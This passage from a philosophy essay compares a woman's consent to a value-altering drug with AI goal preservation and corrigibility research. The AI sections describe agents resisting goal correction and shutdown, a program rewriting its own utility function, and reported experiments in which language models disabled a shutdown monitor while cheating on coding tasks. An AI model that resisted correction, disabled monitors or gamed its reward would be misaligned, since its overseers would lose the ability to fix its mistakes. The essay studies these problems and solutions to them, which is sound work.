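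However, a person can want others to have a power over her that they ought not to have. Enforcing this agreement might mean holding down a sane, frightened woman and injecting her with something that, by the end of the week, will make her stop caring as much about people she now loves, such as the families she has met at the refugee centre. She could take the drug again later, so the loss need not be permanent, but she has good reason to expect that she won't want to. As she sees it, the promised second decision will be made by someone who has already said she prefers the other life. Pettigrew's weights don't help here, because they are a way for a person to choose for all her selves and don't give anyone else the authority to choose for her.

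Chwang observes that it should be harder to back out of a promise to sell one's Beatles albums than a promise to have sex. In the second case, a refusal at the time outweighs any earlier consent. An agreement to let others alter one's values seems to be of this second kind. Courts already tend to award damages for a broken employment contract instead of forcing the employee to do the work, and changing what someone cares about is far more intrusive than forcing her to work.

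Enforceable agreements would also attract people with worse motives than Ana's husband. A sect could ask new members to sign one that covered any later loss of faith. A prison could offer early release to those who agreed to take a drug and gave up the right to stop. On The Brains Blog, the philosopher Katrina Sifferd called a similar offer, early release in exchange for chemical castration, coercive and unjust. Schermer replied to another reader that informed consent rules out coercion. Even if that is true by definition, a court examining the agreement years later would have trouble telling whether the consent had been free.

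On balance, I think nobody should force the antidote on Ana while she is competent, even though she agreed to it. By refusing, she would break a promise, and her husband and children, who put up with a year of the drug because of that promise, could fairly hold that against her. They could also ask her to do everything else she agreed to, such as watching the recording she made beforehand and hearing them out. If she could no longer take in any evidence against the drug, like the second of Weimer's researchers, her case would look much more like the psychiatric ones, and the agreement would be a good reason to treat her.

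The agreement could do more if Ana planned the trial around what others may refuse to give her. Suppose the drug wore off unless she took it every week, and an independent clinic held the only supply. She could instruct the clinic to stop after a year and not to start again for six months. Like the Russian's wife, who keeps her word by not signing, the clinic could keep the agreement without doing anything to her, and Ana's right to refuse treatment would not entitle her to another dose. She might still feel wronged as her concern for strangers faded, and she might look for the drug elsewhere. A year of acting on her new values might also leave habits and friendships that outlasted it. But by the end of the six months she would have lived with both sets of values, and nobody would have overridden a refusal. This works only for a change that needs constant renewal. If a single dose makes the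 change permanent, Ana should assume before she takes it that she will never go back.

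## Goal preservation in AI systems

People who build AI systems can face the same problem as someone who wants to undo a change to another person's values. They may give a system the wrong goal, notice the mistake once the system is running, and want to correct it. But the system will use the wrong goal to assess the correction. If the correction looks bad by that goal, the system has a reason to prevent it.

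Goal preservation is an agent's tendency to keep its current goals and to stop others from changing them, because it is less likely to achieve those goals once it no longer pursues them. An "agent" here is anything that chooses its actions by how well it expects them to achieve a goal. When an agent "refuses" a change, it has only calculated that accepting would achieve its goal less well than some alternative, and it needn't feel anything about the goal.

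### Why an agent would keep its goals

The classic argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, who expected almost all sufficiently advanced systems to protect their goals. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, contains the main steps:

1. An intelligent system takes the actions that are most likely to accomplish its goal.
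2. If it can alter its own software, it can make itself faster or better at learning, which will help with everything it does afterwards.
3. An alteration that changed its goal would also affect everything it did afterwards, because its later actions would serve the new goal.
4. By its present goal, that is usually a bad result.
5. So it will improve itself in other ways but guard its goal.

Omohundro imagines a system that loves books. If a malfunction or an arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning them, it would not only stop collecting books but start destroying them, so it has reason to resist the change. Gandhi refuses the murder pill for the same sort of reason, and the argument doesn't depend on anything specific to Gandhi or books.

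In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) restricts the argument to final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake. Other goals change often. A system whose final goal is to cure malaria, for example, will drop a drug that doesn't work. Bostrom also thinks keeping final goals is in a sense more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any particular copy as long as something goes on pursuing its goal.

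Both list exceptions. If a complicated goal takes up a lot of memory, an agent may delete a part of it that will probably never matter. An agent whose goals others can inspect might also adopt a real desire for revenge, because a credible threat deters attackers, or a real desire to keep its promises, because others will then trade with it. Bostrom adds that an agent may change its goals because someone else wants it to (or wants it not to).

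The most relevant exception for Ana is a goal about one's own goals. Bostrom's example is an agent whose final goals include becoming an agent motivated by compassion. If Ana already wants to care deeply about strangers, the drug gives her something she values now. Omohundro describes a much stranger case, a system that scores itself by how long its stored scoring rule has the value zero, and so does best by rewriting that rule. He doubts that anyone would want to build it.

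Bostrom notes that humans often seem happy to let their values drift. He thinks this is often because they don't know exactly what their values are. But people sometimes change their values knowingly. A man who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. Values he already holds may explain his choice. He may want to become someone who loves a child, or he may want a father's place in society and accept the new values as part of it.

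How widely the argument applies is partly a mathematical question, because "most goals" includes many that nobody has thought of. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to work out what an agent would do if its desires were drawn at random, and finds that instrumental rationality would still bias it towards keeping them. This doesn't guarantee that the agent would keep its desires, but the result doesn't depend on convenient examples.

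### Which values score the future

Omohundro takes for granted that a system will judge a change by the goal it has now. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined what happens without that assumption. In one of their models, an agent has a utility function, a rule that gives each situation a score between 0 and 1. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also chooses which utility function it will have at the next step. It tries to maximise its total score, with later scores counting for less:

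Total = score at step 1 + γ × (score at step 2) + γ² × (score at step 3) + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. The formula does not specify which utility function supplies the scores at steps 2 and 3 if the agent changes its function in between. Everitt and colleagues compare three designs.

A *realistic* agent scores the whole future by its current utility function, and correctly predicts that its later self will act on whatever function it has then. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the function it will have at that step. An *ignorant* agent uses its current function but doesn't foresee that changing the function would change its behaviour.

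Each design gives Ana a different answer about the drug:

| Ana's design | Score for taking the drug | Score for declining | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 5 | 8 | Declines |
| Hedonistic | 9 | 8 | Takes it |
| Ignorant | 8 | 8 | Either |

The ignorant Ana scores both options at 8 because she expects to live exactly as she does now, with or without the drug. She might take it for no reason and then be surprised, if she still could be, to find herself at the food bank on her daughter's birthday.

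Suppose someone then puts the drug in the realistic Ana's coffee. She now judges by her new values, which give staying on the drug a 9 and going back a 3, so she refuses the antidote. She is applying the same rule that led her to decline the drug. This is a very clear case of rational irreversibility, and it doesn't matter whether the drug justified her new values or merely caused them.

The hedonistic Ana also stays on the drug, but because she will rate her life a 9 if she does and would rate it an 8 after the antidote. She isn't attached to her new values, and would switch to another drug if it made her rate any life at all a 10. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to switch to a utility function that gives every situation the highest score.

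In one example, a program learns chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to reset its own utility function so that every outcome scores 1. A hedonistic program enters the command and then has no reason to play well. In the worst case, it tries only to survive so that it keeps getting the perfect score. A realistic program would leave the function alone because it judges the change by its present function, and a later self that didn't care about winning would lose too many games.

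These two designs are the extremes of Pettigrew's weighted sum. The drug was worth 9 − 4*a* to Ana, where *a* was the weight on her present self. Setting *a* to 1 gives the realistic agent's value of 5, and setting it to 0 gives the hedonistic agent's value of 9. The realistic Ana avoids the problem of scale because she only compares numbers in the same row of her table. The hedonistic Ana compares a 9 from one row with an 8 from the other. The formal model allows this comparison because every utility function runs from 0 to 1 and the agent treats the scores as interchangeable.

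Everitt and colleagues' main theorem is that a realistic agent that starts with the best possible plan by its original utility function will make only those changes to itself that leave its later choices just as good by that function. This holds even if the agent can break ties between equally good options however it likes.

In their abstract, Everitt and colleagues describe self-modification as harmless for such agents. But they measure harm by the original utility function, and they admit it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well by that measure. If the designers made a mistake in the function, the agent will preserve the mistake and resist correction. An agent designed to refine its goals as it learned would have a reason to modify itself to stop learning. Judging every change by present values protects an agent's values from improvement as well as from corruption, as Agar's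 rule did when the segregationist used it.

The theorem covers only changes that the agent makes to itself. Everitt and colleagues leave out the possibility that the agent's creator changes it back, and they assume that the agent knows what each self-modification will do. Few people know that much about themselves, and it isn't obvious that an AI system would.

### Can an agent rationally drop a goal?

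Omohundro and Bostrom both treat giving up a goal as a poor way to achieve it. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) agree that it usually is, but deny that an agent who gives up a goal must be irrational.

Arguments that AI systems will preserve their goals start from instrumental, or means-end, rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality*, someone displays it when "she adopts suitable means to her" ends. It does not dictate what those ends should be. This fits Bostrom's view that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. But if rationality requires only that an agent take the means to the goals it has, an agent that lacks a particular goal cannot violate that requirement by failing to pursue it.

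In an example from the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. The next day she no longer cares about the wall and leaves it half painted. Southan, Ward and Semler would say that she never failed to do what her goals required, because she worked toward painting the wall for as long as she had that goal.

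The critic who offered the example thinks that she did, when she decided not to press the button. She still wanted the wall to be blue then, and she knew it wouldn't be unless she kept wanting it. Keeping the goal was a necessary means, and she didn't take it.

Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for someone to give up something she will need later, as Marian would if she poured away her paint. They make an exception when she gives up the goal itself, because then she never has a goal that she is failing to achieve. The critic replies that means-end irrationality consists in not taking the means to one's goal, whether or not one later has an unfulfilled goal.

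The critic seems to be right about Marian. If having no goal on the second day excused her, it would also excuse an agent that destroyed itself on the first night, because that agent would have no goal either. But an agent that has the goal of getting a wall painted plainly serves it badly by destroying itself.

In another example from the discussion, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. She gives up the goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. Nothing seems to have gone wrong, because most people want cake only if they still feel like it when it arrives. (Southan remarks that cake is not the best example.) Marian's goal is different, at least as most readers will imagine it, because she wants the wall to be blue whether or not she still cares tomorrow.

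Ana has desires of both kinds. She wants to do crosswords only while they interest her, so she has no reason now to mind if the drug would end that interest. But she wants someone to look after her children next year, however she feels about them by then. The second kind of desire gives an agent a reason to preserve its goals. Everitt and colleagues built this kind into their realistic agent by having it evaluate the future with its present utility function.

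The paper denies only that rationality requires every agent, however alien, to keep its goals. It allows that an agent may rationally keep them, and it does not predict that an AI will change its goals. Some readers suspected that the argument applied only to agents that never look ahead, or to Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agents, but Southan rejects both readings.

One of the paper's critics argued only that goal preservation is likely, because humans mostly judge the future by what they care about now, current AI systems seem to do so to some extent, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible, but noted that it covers fewer possible minds and makes more assumptions than Omohundro or Bostrom would like. Their original claim was meant to apply to a superintelligence about which we know almost nothing, while the narrower claim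 depends on which systems people build.

### Agents with several goals

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) finds a further gap in the argument. He discusses self-preservation and resistance to shutdown, but the point also applies to preserving goals. Even if resisting a change would help an agent achieve *one* of its goals, it might not serve all of its goals taken together, which could include respect for what people want.

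A program might value both winning at chess and doing as its owner wishes. If the owner wants to retrain it to lose gracefully to a six-year-old, resisting would serve the first goal and violate the second. Whether the program resists depends on how much weight it gives to each goal, which the general argument about goal preservation doesn't specify.

A defender of goal preservation could reply that the program will at least preserve the weight it gives to each goal. If it gives little weight to its owner's wishes and a lot to winning, it will resist any attempt to make it give those wishes more. This seems correct, but it depends heavily on the program's initial goals, since a program that gave great weight to its owner's wishes might let the owner change even that weighting.

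Thorstad is mainly concerned with arguments that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He says these arguments require agents with many different goals to resist shutdown even when their actions are leading to catastrophe, not just in some situations. But he points out that a catastrophe would badly set back many of those goals. So he thinks the arguments need further premises about what AI systems will value and how strongly.

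### Building an agent that accepts correction

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction by its developers, including changes to its goals. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015. In Thorstad's summary, they wanted agents that would

- tolerate or assist their programmers' attempts to alter them or turn them off,
- not manipulate or deceive their programmers,
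- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if these broke, and
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct them as they developed.

Rewarding an agent for accepting a correction is the obvious method, but Ana's scores show why it is hard to get right. On the drug, she scores staying as she is at 9 and taking the antidote at 3. Suppose her husband could add points to the antidote's score. If he adds 5, it scores 8 and she still refuses. If he adds 7, it scores 10 and she starts pestering the doctor for it even when nobody else thinks she needs it. If he adds exactly 6, she is indifferent and won't resist, but she has no reason to mend the doctor's telephone if it breaks, so she fails the third of Soares and colleagues' conditions.

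Elliott Thornley proved a general version of this in 2024, and Thorstad explains the proof. An agent faces a shutdown button that someone may press. It can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely. Given six assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

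Most of the assumptions are standard in decision theory, such as that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A more questionable one is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Many people do care about such things. Ana, while on the drug, might want very much to stay on it and still think it wrong to break into the surgery and pour the antidote down the sink. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told to. Left to himself, the dog would rather eat it, but his preference changes once he hears the request.

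An earlier proposal was to make the agent unsure about what it should aim at. In the "off-switch game", which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2017, a robot tries to do what a human wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. If the human reaches for the switch, that is evidence that the human dislikes what the robot is doing, so the robot has a reason to let itself be switched off. Ana would be like this robot if she took the drug, remained uncertain how much strangers should matter, and trusted her husband's judgement about that more than her own. The method works only if the robot already aims at what the human wants, and it can fail when each of them has only part of the relevant information.

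The economist Rubi Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, starts from almost any goal and constructs a version that accepts changes. The agent first gains the power to reject any update at no cost. This sounds like the reverse of what one would want, but it means that the agent no longer gains anything by tampering with the button, hiding its mistakes or deceiving its developers, since it could simply say no. The agent then receives a new goal. For each action, it gets the score that the action would have earned under the old goal if it had rejected all updates, whether or not it really does reject them. If it accepts, it also gets a small bonus:

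New score = (old score of the action if the agent rejects updates) + (δ if it accepts them)

The bonus, δ, can be tiny. Suppose that it is 0.1 and that sabotaging the doctor's supply of antidote would cost Ana 1 point in trouble. On the drug, her options would look like this:

| What Ana does | Score by her later values | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the supply alone and refuses the antidote | 9 | 9 |
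| Leaves the supply alone and accepts it | 3 | 9.1 |
| Sabotages the supply but would refuse anyway | 8 | 8 |
| Sabotages the supply but would accept | 8 | 8.1 |

If Ana were not allowed to refuse, sabotage would be her best option by her later values, scoring 8 against 3. Once she can refuse freely, sabotage wastes effort. With the new scores, she leaves the supply alone and takes the antidote.

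She does this even though her old life is still worth only 3 by her later values. The method depends on the agent being *myopic*, meaning that it cares only about the score for its present choice and receives that score before anything else happens. The score can reflect long-term results, because it is a prediction of how well the action would have served the old goal. But the agent gains nothing from still having that goal next week. If Ana cared about next week, she would see that the 9.1 was for a life she was about to lose.

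Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible in the sense that an agent's best actions would be the same if the goal were guaranteed to survive any properly sent update. Until someone requests an update, an agent with the new goal can perform exactly as well on the old goal as it would have before. This is an advantage over some rival methods. Thorstad objects that the technical solutions he examines improve safety but greatly reduce performance.

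Hudson tested the method in two simple computer worlds made of square tiles. In one, an agent had to cross a tile that sometimes triggered a shutdown request. It was meant to accept requests from an approved source and disable an unapproved one. It usually did so with Hudson's method and almost never with the alternatives, which included extra rewards for accepting. In the other world, an agent picked fruit, and picking unripe fruit under supervision led to a change of goal. Large rewards for accepting the change worked nearly as well as Hudson's method there, but they sometimes led the agent to ignore ripe fruit beside it and seek out supervised fruit in order to have its goal changed.

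In a third experiment, three language models received the new goal only as a written instruction. They were working on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. When their goal was just to pass and they knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the corrigible version of the goal, they disabled it 1% of the time. The instruction therefore made the models easier to stop, but they cheated about as often with either goal.

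The proofs cover only what Hudson calls "basic" goals, which place no value on the agent's having any particular goal. Many human values are not basic in this sense. A mother may want her children to flourish and also want to keep loving them, and Agar's case against becoming a pod person depends largely on attachments of the second kind. An agent that valued its devotion for its own sake would still have a reason to protect that devotion from change.

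Hudson mentions other limits. A corrigible agent can do serious damage before anyone sends a correction, and it may block a correction by accident. The method also doesn't guarantee that the corrections will be good. Whoever controls the approved channel can replace a goal that benefits most people with one that benefits only a few, so Hudson wants rules about who may send updates and what those updates may change.

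### Trained models

The agents in these proofs have goals that someone has written down. Today's language models get their dispositions from training, and nobody can read a utility function from their internals, so researchers have to test them to find out what they do. Some trained models have acted to stop developers from removing their values through further training, although most of the 25 that Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues studied in 2025 did not.

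Tests of whether models resist shutdown have also given mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found in 2026 that three of 13 leading models usually kept working on a task after learning that they were about to be switched off. Thorstad, who reviews the study, doesn't find this very surprising, because the models had instructions to finish the task. A plain instruction to comply reduced the rate of resistance to 2% or less in two of the three, but only to 72% in the other. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to shut down or gave a reason for it. Some of what looked like self-preservation was therefore probably confusion about which instruction took priority. Nothing in the task threatened the models' values, so these results are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a change in its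 values.

One can also ask a model whether it approves of its values. In January 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a "constitution" that describes the character it wants Claude to have and that it uses in training. Anthropic acknowledges in the document that training shapes Claude's endorsement of it, so the company does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that it got things right.

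As with Ana's drug, Claude's endorsement of its constitution is weak evidence that the constitution is right if training on a seriously mistaken one would have produced endorsement almost as reliably. Anthropic can also keep adjusting the training until the model approves, which weakens the evidence further. Anthropic says it wants to know where Claude disagrees. Disagreement should be more informative, though a model could have picked up an objection from the many human objections in its training data.

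In its constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI, while allowing it to object openly. This is partly because imperfect training might give a model mistaken values that it does not recognize as mistaken. In effect, Anthropic is trying to add a value that will make mistakes in the other values easier to repair. This added value resembles Ana's promise to her husband to take the antidote after a year, which gave her a reason to go back that the drug did not remove. But the disposition to accept correction comes from the same imperfect training as the model's other values, and a model's assurance that it has this disposition is weak evidence for the same reason that its other endorsements are.

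### How far the human case is similar

A person and a realistic agent can both defend values that someone else installed without being confused or dishonest. Beth's dean had brainwashers turn her into a tireless philosopher. If she turned down an offer to change her back, she would be using her judgement competently, and so would the chess program if it refused to let its owner teach it to lose.

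Beth, however, has motives besides her new love of philosophy. She may be tired, miss her friends, worry that her work has got worse, or distrust a dean who would do such a thing. Any of these might lead her to accept an offer that her love of philosophy alone would have made her refuse. People are also often unsure what they value, so they may treat a friend's alarm as a reason to reconsider. The realistic agent, by contrast, has a single utility function and no uncertainty about it. Trained models may well be closer to people in this respect than to the agents in the proofs, since they learn from human writing, which is full of conflicting aims.

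Evidence from humans is also harder to interpret because people may refuse to reverse a change for physical reasons. A Parkinson's patient may keep a stimulator that has changed his personality because it lets him walk, and someone may stay on a drug because withdrawal is miserable. An agent that has only beliefs and a utility function has no such reasons, so its refusal to change back follows directly from its values.

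Developers can keep a copy of a program from before a change, run it beside the new version, and ask both the same questions, which nobody can do with Ana. They would not have to rely on the later version's memory of the earlier one, so they could find out much more easily what had changed. This would not help them decide which version was right, since each would still judge by its own values.

A change of goals can also harm a person in a way it may not harm an AI. Southan points out in the discussion of the timing paper that if consistent values are good for someone, she is worse off when she stops caring about consistency, even if she has broken no rule of means-end rationality. An AI with no well-being could not be worse off in this way. So someone who accepts the timing objection can still think Ana should protect some of her values for her own good.

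People and AI systems differ in their rights, which matters most for what others may do to them. A competent adult may refuse the antidote even if a stranger gave her the drug. The agents in Everitt and colleagues' proofs have no such right because they have no interests for it to protect. Developers also routinely retrain models without asking them. If some AI system had interests of its own, developers would have to justify doing this, and people would have to ask whether it is acceptable to build a mind that lets its makers rewrite it.

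Most people would find such a disposition alarming in a person. Suppose the doctor could add an ingredient to Ana's drug that made her accept any later change to her values, provided it came from him. Her husband might be relieved at first, because she would agree to take the antidote. But she would accept a drug that made her cruel just as readily, and her family would have to hope that the doctor never wanted to give her one.
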